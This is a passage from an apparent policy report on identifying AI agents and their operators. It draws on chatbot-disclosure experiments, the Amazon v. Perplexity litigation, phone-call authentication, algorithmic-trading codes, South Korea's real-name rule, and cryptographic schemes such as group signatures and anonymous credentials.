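A company can lose sales by disclosing that its agent is a machine. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, ran a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, who received sales calls from either a human or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot didn't reveal what it was, it sold as well as experienced staff and about four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curter and thought it less knowledgeable, although its performance was the same.

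Disclosure can also reduce cooperation. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had about 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Bots that people believed to be human got more cooperation than real humans did, but this advantage disappeared when the players learned they were playing with bots.

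Both experiments predate modern language models, and people have since become far more used to talking to AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) suggests the penalty isn't universal. The experiment randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Applicants knew when the interviewer was an AI. Those interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI. An applicant might reasonably expect a machine to be more patient or less biased, whereas a customer has less to gain from a sales call by a bot.

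Disclosure also doesn't always protect the person who receives it. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy. Some saw a label crediting an expert AI, some saw one crediting a human expert, and the rest saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

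People who know they are dealing with a machine may reject a good offer and still be persuaded by a bad argument. Disclosure can still be justified, because people can have a right to know something even when it doesn't improve their decisions. But operators who disclose can lose business to those who don't, so a voluntary rule is likely to fail where operators can profit by not disclosing.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

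Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for where to go next. The customer's own browser then sends the request to Amazon. Because the customer is logged in, the visit looks to Amazon like any other visit by that person.

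According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify the Assistant in the User-Agent line, which identifies a browser to a website, but Perplexity declined. SCC Online (2026) reports that Amazon had made clear it could use that line to block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* sets out the two positions. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past Amazon's technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to protect its income from advertising and from persuading shoppers to spend more by suppressing a competing product.

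On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had held that a platform can shut out a third party even if users have willingly given that party their passwords. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, barring Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and requiring it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

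### Why the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges reasoned that "whoever" refers to a person. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so the user, whose browser sent every request, was the one who had accessed Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

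The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using an AI browser. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, part of that evidence was a concern that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for the customer.

The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges were deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win its claims under the two computer-access laws, so the final outcome could differ. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), and what would happen if an agent had more autonomy or if the AI company's servers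 contacted the website directly. Asha's assistant runs on company A's servers and contacts the hotel itself, so A couldn't safely rely on the decision.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider its August ruling, which had sent the case back to the lower court. A software industry group supported the request, arguing that the ruling made it very unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September.

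### What Amazon can still enforce by contract

In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept. A website that loses under the CFAA may do better with a contract claim. LinkedIn failed to convince the Ninth Circuit that hiQ was probably violating the CFAA by copying public profiles. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

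A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers accept its terms when they open an account, so Amazon could close the account of a customer who breaks a ban on AI agents, or in principle sue the customer. To enforce the terms against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted them too. Otherwise it would need another legal theory, such as unfair competition. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves users if Perplexity is "off the hook". Users could be held responsible for how the Assistant identified itself, even though Perplexity made that decision.

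The Ninth Circuit decided only that, on these facts, Perplexity's conduct probably wasn't hacking, not that agents may hide from websites. The court attributed the access to the user but left open whether Perplexity could be liable for what the Assistant did, so the party that accesses a website and the party that answers for the agent can be different.

### Does an agent in the user's browser owe the site a disclosure?

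Supporters of Perplexity's position see the Assistant as part of the customer's own equipment. The EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. People already use software to fill in forms, block advertisements and read pages aloud, and they don't normally have to announce it. A duty to disclose such tools could also reveal private facts. A screen reader user, for example, might have to tell every shop that they are blind.

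They also fear what websites would do with the information. Amazon wanted the identifying line partly so it could block the Assistant. A shop could instead show agents higher prices or hide discounts from them. A shop that earns money from advertisements has a reason to prefer customers who look at the page themselves. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the Ninth Circuit's opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

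Amazon's argument is about control over its own property. In its request for reconsideration, described in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, the company complained that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" entering their secure systems. Agents can make mistakes faster than people can, and hidden text on a page can hijack them. A shop that can't recognise agents can't ask for an extra confirmation before an expensive order, or work out afterwards why a hundred customers bought the wrong item on the same day. Goldman sees merit in both positions. He thinks website owners need some power to refuse visitors to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim more than they should.

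Existing disclosure laws do little to settle the question. The EU's rule doesn't apply when the Assistant deals only with Amazon's software, though it would if the Assistant chatted with a human in customer service. Utah's rule for consumers suggests a compromise in which an agent would not identify itself while browsing but would answer truthfully if the site asked at checkout. That would let a shop add its extra confirmation without tracking every tool its visitors use.

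Under a duty to disclose, a shop that wanted no agents could ask every visitor whether it was a machine and turn away the agents that answered honestly, leaving only dishonest agents with access. The duty will be much easier to defend if it comes with limits on when a large platform may refuse a customer's chosen agent or charge that customer more.

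## Has compulsory identification worked elsewhere?

Rules for identifying AI agents are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. But governments have tried compulsory identification for automated phone calls, share trading by computer and comments under news stories. It is routine in trading and has partly worked for phone calls. South Korea's rule for online comments lasted five years before a court struck it down.

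### How an American phone company signs a call

Phone scammers often spoof their calls, making somebody else's number appear on the recipient's screen. Since 30 June 2021, US rules have required most phone companies to counter spoofing with STIR/SHAKEN, a system of digital signatures for calls.

Suppose a dentist in Ohio calls a patient. The dentist's phone company attaches a signed piece of data to the call, containing the dentist's number, the phone company's name, and a grade of A, B or C for how much the company knows about the caller. The patient's phone company checks the signature with the matching public key. It can then use the grade and other clues to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it. The signature identifies the dentist's phone company but not the dentist, so an investigator has to ask that company who made the call, much as the hotel in Lisbon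 would have to ask company A about Asha.

Anyone can publish a key and start signing under Web Bot Auth, but a phone company needs a certificate before it can sign calls. To get one, it must have a company code, a revenue form on file and an entry in the government's Robocall Mitigation Database. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), points out that none of these conditions tests whether the company is legitimate. Companies used to be able to sign with someone else's certificate. Since September 2025, the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) has required them to use their own, so the signature should at least identify the right phone company.

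TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) shows how often each grade appears, using data from hundreds of phone companies that buy its software.

| Grade | What the phone company asserts | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
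| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Overall, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, up from 44.4% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. The three grades add up to only 47.5%, a gap that TransNexus doesn't explain. Many signatures get lost on the way because they travel only over internet-based phone networks, and older equipment drops them. TNS reports that in 2025, 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. In *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, TransNexus says it suspects that some companies deliberately use old equipment to "launder" their identity from the calls they carry.

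Robocalls (automated calls) made up 3.2% of calls in August. If that figure includes unsigned calls, 1,000 calls would contain 32 robocalls, of which about 14, or 43%, would be signed, based on the table's percentages. So robocalls are signed nearly as often as other calls, and a signature alone is weak evidence of whether a call is wanted. The grade is more useful, since a call graded C is about five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A.

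But companies that sign a high proportion of robocalls often give their calls good grades. Among the ten signers with the highest proportion, 71% of signed calls carried an A. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls did. The American Bankers Association found that more than half of 12,900 calls spoofing the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers had an A or a B. These sources may be biased, since they have products to sell or losses to complain about, and their samples aren't comparable. However, even the industry body that oversees signing accepts that false grades are a problem.

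It is also unclear whether the system has reduced unwanted calls. The FCC received 906,622 informal robocall complaints from 2020 to 2024, a significant decrease according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*. But phone companies were also blocking more calls in those years, so signatures may explain only part of the decrease.

### The fake Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a local Democratic organiser who was not involved.

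Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the calls. He hired Voice Broadcasting, which used Life Corp., which used Lingo Telecom to put the calls on the public network. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) describes how Lingo originated 3,978 of the calls and gave them an A-level attestation. Lingo relied on its customer's assurance and hadn't checked whether anyone in this chain had a right to the organiser's number.

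Investigators found the people involved quickly. Life Corp. answered a subpoena 17 days after the calls, and the FCC later fined Kramer $6 million. The signatures did much less to protect voters on the day of the calls, because an A-level signature made the calls less likely to be blocked or flagged as suspicious.

Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) reported that the FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo and settled for $1 million and a compliance plan. The settlement came to about $250 for each falsely graded call. If a phone company earns one cent per call, a $250 penalty outweighs the earnings as long as the company expects to pay it on more than one false grade in 25,000. For a billion falsely graded calls, the regulator would have to penalise 40,000, ten times as many as in Lingo's case. The FCC's *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026) proposes per-call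 penalties for companies that fail to check their customers, which would make large offenders pay more but wouldn't make them easier to catch.

### Who loses the right to sign?

Phone companies may accept calls only from companies listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database, so removal from it is a harsher sanction than most fines. In August 2025 the FCC removed over 1,200 companies at once. According to the FCC (2025), they had failed to keep their certifications accurate, which is easier to prove than that a company vouched for callers it didn't know. Removing a company for the calls it carries takes longer. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes a company that was warned in September 2025, kept carrying suspected scam calls, and was removed from the database in March 2026.

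The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), the industry body that controls signing rights, has been more lenient. STI-GA (2026) reports that 99 companies lost their signing rights in 2025 for not paying their fees, and another 99 for not supplying the revenue data used to calculate those fees. Only seven lost them after the FCC had deleted their database entries. STI-GA told the FCC that it had never permanently withdrawn a company's signing rights on its own initiative for any other reason, including false grades.

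A few carriers seem to be responsible for most illegal robocalls. ZipDX, which analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in its data. Other phone companies keep accepting traffic from such carriers because they earn money on it.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed that every phone company vet the companies it takes calls from. Each phone company would have to collect a real business address, the owners' identity documents, and details of any investigations in the past five years. The FCC thought stricter checks were more practical for phone companies than for callers, because there were about 10,900 providers in its Robocall Mitigation Database and 471 million phone lines in the country. In July, the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposed ways to stop companies from returning to the database after removal.

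Calls from abroad are harder to trace. The US company that first receives one usually has no relationship with the caller and gives it a C, which at best shows where the call entered the country. STI-GA is preparing to recognise other countries' signatures, after background checks on the bodies that run those systems. Meanwhile the FCC is shutting some foreign companies out. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

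### Algorithms on the stock exchange

Since January 2018, the European Union's MiFID II rules have required trading venues to identify algorithms in their order records. Each record shows which firm submitted the order, which client it was for, who made the investment decision and who carried it out. If a program made the decision, the firm enters the program's code where a person's identifier would otherwise go. Each program needs its own code, and the firm can't reuse an old one.

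The code doesn't name a person, but the firm must be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, trading desk or client, responsible for every order it has sent, partly so that it can cancel the orders immediately if a program malfunctions. A regulator can therefore use the venue's record to trace an order to a firm and a program, then use the firm's records to find whoever was in charge.

India has extended compulsory identification to individuals who trade with software. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, SEBI, requires algorithmic orders that arrive through a broker's software interface to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. This includes orders from programs that traders write themselves. If a trader buys the program from a software company, that company counts as the broker's agent,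 and the broker must answer for it.

There has been little time to see whether India's rules work. SEBI (2025) moved the start from August to October 2025 after brokers and software vendors objected, then extended the timetable again the day before the new deadline. The last brokers had until April 2026 to comply.

Europe's rules have run for longer, but there seems to be no published estimate of how many traders were caught only because of them. Individual cases suggest that the firm was easy to identify anyway. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators, who had kept the EU's rules after Brexit, fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024. They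 would have found Citigroup without algorithm codes, because an exchange knows which member sent each order. The codes are more useful for telling programs apart inside a large firm, where hundreds may be trading at once.

Identification also doesn't show whether an order is fraudulent. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, tried to mislead other traders on a Chicago exchange by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. US authorities said he had contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010. He traded through regulated brokers, and the exchange had queried his orders, but police didn't arrest him until 2015.

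### Why it helps to have a broker in the middle

An exchange accepts orders only from its members and from clients who trade through them. Asha can't send her program's orders straight to the exchange, however well she hides her identity, so she needs a broker willing to submit them under its own name.

The broker has a licence, capital and an office, and it expects to be in business next year. Unlike the operator with only 400 in the fake reviews example, it can pay a large fine, so the threat of one works. That threat also gives the broker a reason to check who Asha is, cap the size of her orders and ask for a deposit. The regulator can supervise the brokers and leave them to deal with their customers, so it doesn't have to find every amateur with a trading program.

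Phone companies are intermediaries too, but many have less to lose. Signing rights cost the smallest companies only $450 a year, and until the FCC tightens its checks, someone whose company is removed from the database may be able to register another company. Making intermediaries responsible works best if they can't cheaply disappear either.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted on them. Sites typically checked the user's name against the 13-digit resident registration number that the state gives each citizen. This made users traceable, though they could still post under a nickname. In 2009 the government extended the requirement to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

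Abuse fell, but estimates of how much differ. The Korean communications regulator found that malicious comments dropped from 13.9% of the total to 13.0% in the first year, a relative fall of about 6%. Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), reported that swearing and similar language fell by as much as 30% overall. However, people who commented only once or twice changed most, while the heaviest commenters changed little. That is discouraging for efforts to stop an operator with forty review accounts, who is more like a heavy commenter than like someone who loses their temper once.

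Collecting the data also exposed users to theft. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate, a web portal, and Cyworld, a social network, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included encrypted resident registration numbers. Korean websites had collected these numbers before 2007, so the rule wasn't the only reason they held so much data, but it required large sites to keep verifying people. Such thefts also weaken verification, because a person with somebody else's name and number can pass the check and have their posts attributed to the victim.

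Foreign websites could avoid the rule. Rather than verify users' identities, YouTube switched off uploads and comments in April 2009 for anyone who had set their country to South Korea. Users could get both features back by choosing another country in their settings.

On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It found that the rule's benefits were not clear enough to justify restricting free speech and people's control over their personal data. Illegal posts had not fallen noticeably, users had moved to foreign sites, and people without a resident registration number had trouble posting. The court also thought the authorities had less intrusive options, such as tracing internet addresses after an offence, removing posts and awarding damages.

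The ruling's reasoning applies only partly to AI agents. An agent has no right to free speech, but its operator does, so compulsory identification for agents that post political opinions would meet much the same objection. The objection is weaker for an agent that books hotel rooms, because the hotel needs to know who will pay. A register of agents' operators would tempt thieves, as the Korean numbers did, unless the checks used one of the privacy techniques that avoid storing identity data.

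### Which conditions hold for AI agents?

| | US phone calls | Automated trading in the EU and India | South Korean comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the actor? | The phone company that signs the call | A licensed broker or trading firm | The website, after checking a name and number |
| What does a false voucher cost? | Usually nothing; about $250 a call for Lingo | Fines, and possibly the licence | Little, if a stolen number passed the check |
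| Can others shut out unidentified actors? | Only partly, because many honest calls arrive unsigned | Yes | Yes, on the sites covered |
| What happens across borders? | Most foreign calls get a C | Foreign traders need access through a member | Foreign sites could stay outside the rule |

Card payments by AI agents come closest to the stock exchange. Asha's bank has checked her identity, the hotel's bank has checked the hotel, and the card network has rules on who bears fraud losses. An agent needs an account to pay by card, wherever it runs. As with Visa's protocol, though, a payment doesn't show what Asha permitted, and a stolen card leads to the wrong person. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency from its own wallet may not need a bank.

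Closed platforms meet some of the conditions. GitHub or an online marketplace can refuse any agent without an account and apply the same rule to operators in every country. But platforms face little penalty for vouching carelessly. Moltbook displayed an owner's X handle after a single post, and wasn't liable if the handle couldn't be traced to anyone. A government could copy India and make a marketplace liable for damage caused by any agent whose operator it can't identify. The marketplace would then have to decide how much checking was worth paying for, and would probably turn away some honest operators who lacked the right documents.

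The open web has almost none of the conditions that make trading rules enforceable. Anyone can sign an agent's requests without a licence, and creating a false identity takes only a new subdomain. A website that refused all unidentified visitors would lose human customers, and one that refused only unidentified agents would miss those that look like people. The agent's server may also be in a country that ignores the rule. American phone companies need permission to sign calls, yet by Numeracle's count almost half of illegal calls still carry the top grade. A law that only ordered agents to identify themselves would probably achieve less than the phone rules have.

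The companies that rent out AI models and servers are the nearest equivalent to brokers. Many have money and a reputation to protect, and they can cut off a customer within minutes. A country could require them to verify their customers and pay for harm caused by any they fail to identify, starting with customers who run agents on a large scale. Small providers abroad and people running open-weight models on their own computers would be harder to reach.

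## Can an operator be accountable without being known to everyone?

If a country required companies that rent out AI models to verify every customer, those companies would hold the names of millions of people alongside records of what each customer's agents had done. Fraud victims would want easy access to these names, but most of the people on file would have done nothing wrong, and some would have good reasons to hide their names from websites, employers or governments.

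### The case against naming everyone

Flanagan looks at what identifying an agent can reveal about its user. People might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or to manage an illness, or to look for new work without their current clients finding out. Browsing histories already reveal some of this, but an agent's instructions can reveal much more because they include the user's purpose and limits. Visits to three airline websites don't show where someone is going, whereas an agent's request might specify a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the user to a job interview without their current employer knowing.

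No single company needs all of that, but Flanagan worries that identifiers meant to establish trust in agents could let companies piece it together. If Asha's assistant shows the same ID to a hotel, a heart clinic and a recruiter, anyone who obtains all three logs can match the ID. If the hotel has her name, they can then link her to the other two records. Trackers already do something similar with devices. Princeton CITP (2026), a university centre for technology policy, describes how they record a person's email address at login together with the device's "fingerprint", the features that make it recognisable. They can then identify the person elsewhere, even in a private browsing window.

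Anonymity also protects speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled for Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax in Ohio. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) quotes the court's description of anonymous speech as "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". The paper adds that people must also feel anonymous, or fear will keep them quiet. A dissident whose agent criticises the government has most to fear from that government, because it can order a registry to hand over names.

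Finally, a store of names attracts thieves, as South Korea's real-name rule showed. A leak would be worse if it also revealed what people's agents had been doing. Asha could replace a stolen bank card, but she couldn't undo her employer learning that she is looking for another job.

Few of these objections require operators to be untraceable. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that if nobody could ever trace an agent, its operator would have immunity. It proposes letting a trusted party confirm that someone is accountable for the agent, without revealing the operator's name to anyone the agent deals with.

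### How a group signature works

The cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst proposed group signatures in 1991. A group signature shows that a member of a group signed a message without revealing which one, but a designated party can identify the signer if needed.

Suppose a registry checks operators' passports, and a separate office, the opener, can recover their names. Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures*, define the procedure for groups whose members come and go. For a hotel review by Asha's agent, it would go like this:

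1. Join: Asha creates a key pair and proves who she is. The registry certifies her key and records her name. She gives her agent the resulting signing key, part of which the registry never sees.
2. Sign: The agent signs the review.
3. Verify: The travel site checks the signature against one public key for the whole group. It learns that a current member signed exactly this review, but not which member.
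4. Open: In a dispute, the opener uses its own secret key to recover Asha's identity. It also produces a proof that she was the signer, which a court can check without trusting the opener.
5. Revoke: If the registry expels Asha, it publishes an update. Her agent can no longer sign for later periods, but its earlier signatures stay valid.

In a common design, the signature has two parts:

```
signature = (C, π)
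C = the signer's identity, encrypted with the opener's public key
π = a proof that C contains the identity of a certified member
    who signed this review
```

The second part is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If Asha put somebody else's identity into C, she couldn't produce a valid π. The encryption uses fresh random numbers each time, so two of her reviews contain different values of C, and only the opener can tell that they have the same author.

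A good scheme also protects members from false accusations. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, 2025) calls this non-frameability. In the strongest versions, even a dishonest registry and opener working together can't forge Asha's signature, because neither has her private key. A thief who copies the key from her computer can still sign as her.

The registry and the opener still have considerable power. Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn point out in *Fully Distributed Group Signatures* that the opener can unmask any member at will, and that a dishonest registry can issue bogus credentials that produce valid signatures nobody can trace to a member. They argue for spreading both jobs across several parties.

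Bootle and colleagues found a problem in some schemes that revoke members by publishing a list of those expelled. Someone who joined in June could produce a signature that appeared to date from March, because she wasn't on March's list. That could mislead an investigator trying to find out who ran an agent in March. One remedy is to tie each member's certificate to the date they joined.

### Credentials with no name to open

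Anonymous credentials usually have no opener, so no one can recover a user's name from the credential, but a website can still limit what each user does. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes them for agents because signed requests identify only the company that runs an agent. Cloudflare wrote that extending those signatures to individual users would create an unacceptable privacy risk. Even its later Hashed User ID would let websites combine their records on a person if they all saw the same code for that person.

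The simplest version uses a blind signature, in which the issuer signs something it can't read. Asha's agent picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, which signs it. The agent then removes the disguise, which leaves a signed number that the issuer has never seen. The agent presents this to a website as a token, and the website checks the signature and makes sure nobody has used the number before. If company A limits each customer to 100 tokens an hour, no customer's agent can make more than 100 requests an hour. Even working together, the issuer and the website can't tell which customer a token came from.

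But once Asha has her tokens, nobody can cancel them, so an abusive user can keep spending them until they run out. Anonymous Credit Tokens, a newer design, hide a counter inside the credential. Suppose the hotel lets each customer hold three rooms without paying. For each hold, the agent proves that its counter is above zero without revealing the number, and receives a new credential with the counter one lower. If the hotel detects abuse, it can decline to issue the next credential.

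These methods make it hard to hold anyone accountable over time. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an IETF draft built on a related design, acknowledges that websites can't use it to keep lists of banned agents or to audit an agent's behaviour. A website could slow an agent down but couldn't recognise it as the one that posted a false review the week before.

A personhood credential solves that problem by giving its holder a lasting pseudonym at each service. In the proposal by Adler and colleagues, an issuer confirms that someone is a real person and gives each person at most one credential. The holder's pseudonym at the travel site is different from their pseudonyms elsewhere, and the issuer can't connect them. If the site bans the pseudonym, the holder can't use that credential to sign up again.

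People could get credentials from several issuers, so that no single institution controls access, but each person could hold only a limited number. The operator in the earlier example wanted forty accounts for fake reviews and expected each to earn 2.50. If the site accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, the operator could open only five accounts and would earn 12.50 instead of 100.

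An agent could also use its user's credential to show that it acts for a real person. Adler and colleagues admit that this wouldn't be enough for a lawsuit, which needs an identifiable defendant. They also note that about 850 million people have no official identification, so a website that accepted only credentials based on government documents would exclude them.

| Method | Can a website keep out a known abuser? | Can anyone recover the name? |
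|---|---|---|
| Group signature | Yes, if the registry revokes the membership | Yes, the opener can |
| Anonymous tokens | Only in some designs, by refusing to renew them | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, by banning the pseudonym | No |

Designers can add an opener to an anonymous credential, which makes it work much like a group signature. They can also remove the opener from a group signature. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) describes ring signatures, in which the signer picks a set of people and signs as one of them, with no manager and no way to open the signature. A ring signature might suit a whistleblower who wants to prove that one of a company's 200 employees wrote a message.

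### A false post, from complaint to name

Suppose an agent called Quill falsely writes on the travel site that Rui, who manages the hotel in Lisbon, steals from guests' rooms. Quill's operator is a member of the registry, and every post carries a group signature.

1. Rui complains to the site. It saves the post and its signature, hides the post from readers, and forwards the complaint to Quill's account. If the operator apologises and publishes a correction, Rui may not need a name.
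2. Nobody replies, so Rui sues an unnamed defendant and asks the court to have the signature opened. He provides evidence that the accusation is false and that guests have cancelled bookings because of it.
3. The court lets the operator object through the site without giving a name. It checks that Rui's claim could succeed, that he has tried less intrusive remedies, and that he is asking about this post only.
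4. The court orders the opener to open that one signature. The opener returns a name and a proof, and the court checks the proof.
5. The court gives the name to Rui's lawyer, for use in this case only.

Rui still has to win the case. The operator may say that Quill wrote the post unprompted, but Rui can now demand the agent's instructions and logs.

Most of the protection comes from the court's checks in step 3, which the cryptography doesn't enforce, since the opener's key would work without a court order. Scott Shambaugh didn't think MJ Rathbun's post was libellous, so forwarding his complaint in step 1 would have helped him more than step 3.

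Some variants let an authority find everything one member has signed, while other members stay anonymous. If Quill's operator had forty accounts on the site, this would expose the other thirty-nine. It would also expose anything else the operator's agents had signed, such as political posts, so a court should demand stronger grounds before allowing it.

### China's two-agency system

China has built a national identity system for agents in which no single agency can uncover a name on its own. A July 2026 paper by He and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations involved in the system, described it before a launch planned for the third quarter. Using the system is voluntary, though services can require it.

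A user first proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly through a face check. The ministry gives a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number instead of the user's name. The center links that number to the agent's key and issues a credential for the agent to show to services. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to get the number from the center and then use it to get the name from the ministry.

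The websites involved have no names to leak, and a thief who broke into either agency would get only half of the link. But He and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the system. No technical barrier stops a government from tracing people by ordering both agencies to cooperate. The system doesn't tell people that an authority has traced them. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to see who was traced and why. The center can also see all of one person's agents together and, on an official request, cut them off.

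He and colleagues conclude that such a system is defensible only where courts genuinely restrain the tracing authority. They decline to say whether China's courts do. A Chinese dissident who used the system could hide their identity from shops, but the state could still trace them.

They also concede that a cryptographic threshold would resist abuse better. For example, the opener's key could be split into five shares, with any three needed to open a name. A court, a privacy regulator, a bar association, a consumer group and a journalists' union could each hold one. Two corrupt holders could not open a name by themselves. But if the government appointed all five holders, the arrangement would add little protection. Requiring more shares would also make it harder to open names for good reasons.

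### Collusion, borrowed names and foreign registries

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, as agents in China's system do, companies can pool their records and build a profile of it without anyone revealing the name behind it. What the agent writes may also reveal its user. An agent that books one family's medical appointments, for instance, is fairly easy to link to that family. Group signatures avoid the shared identifier, but they can't hide what an agent writes or stop the opener from secretly selling names to a company.

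A more ordinary problem is that people can lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass a check for a fee and hand over the account. In China's system, a person proves their identity once and can then link any number of agents, so one recruit could lend their name to a thousand agents run by someone else. Credentials that expire, repeated checks and a cap on agents per person would all make this harder, though each would also inconvenience honest users.

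Other countries may not cooperate. If Quill's operator had registered abroad, Rui's court could ask the foreign opener for the name but might get no answer. Refusing is sometimes right. He et al. argue that a country with strong courts shouldn't reveal operators' names to a country without them, and predict that agents will end up divided between the two groups of countries. A website could refuse credentials from registries that ignore reasonable court orders, but it would also turn away honest people from those registries' countries. Asking agents with such credentials for a deposit would be less drastic.

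### Controls that don't need a name

The safeguards Loosemore recommends for actions also protect privacy. Asha's bank could cap what her assistant spends and ask her to confirm anything unusual, and the hotel could let her cancel free of charge for 24 hours. None of this requires her to tell the hotel more about herself than the booking needs.

Somebody must also keep a running total of spending, or several sub-agents could together exceed the cap. *Provable Authority* (2026) deals with this by reserving the money before each action. If Asha's total limit is €150 and one agent reserves €140, a second agent's request for €140 fails, even if it arrives only a moment later. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds human approval for individual actions, which the person can give on a different device from the one the agent uses.

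Some actions have no obvious way to be capped or reversed. A false accusation, for example, involves no sum of money to cap, and deleting it doesn't undo its effect on people who have already read it. Loosemore thinks the payment industry's methods are promising but doesn't know whether they will work for benefits, health or housing.

### What a deposit can cover

Money set aside in advance can compensate victims even if nobody finds the operator. Suppose company A's assistant makes 1,000 bookings a month, 1% of them go wrong, and each mistake costs somebody €200:

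expected harm = 1,000 × 0.01 × €200 = €2,000 a month

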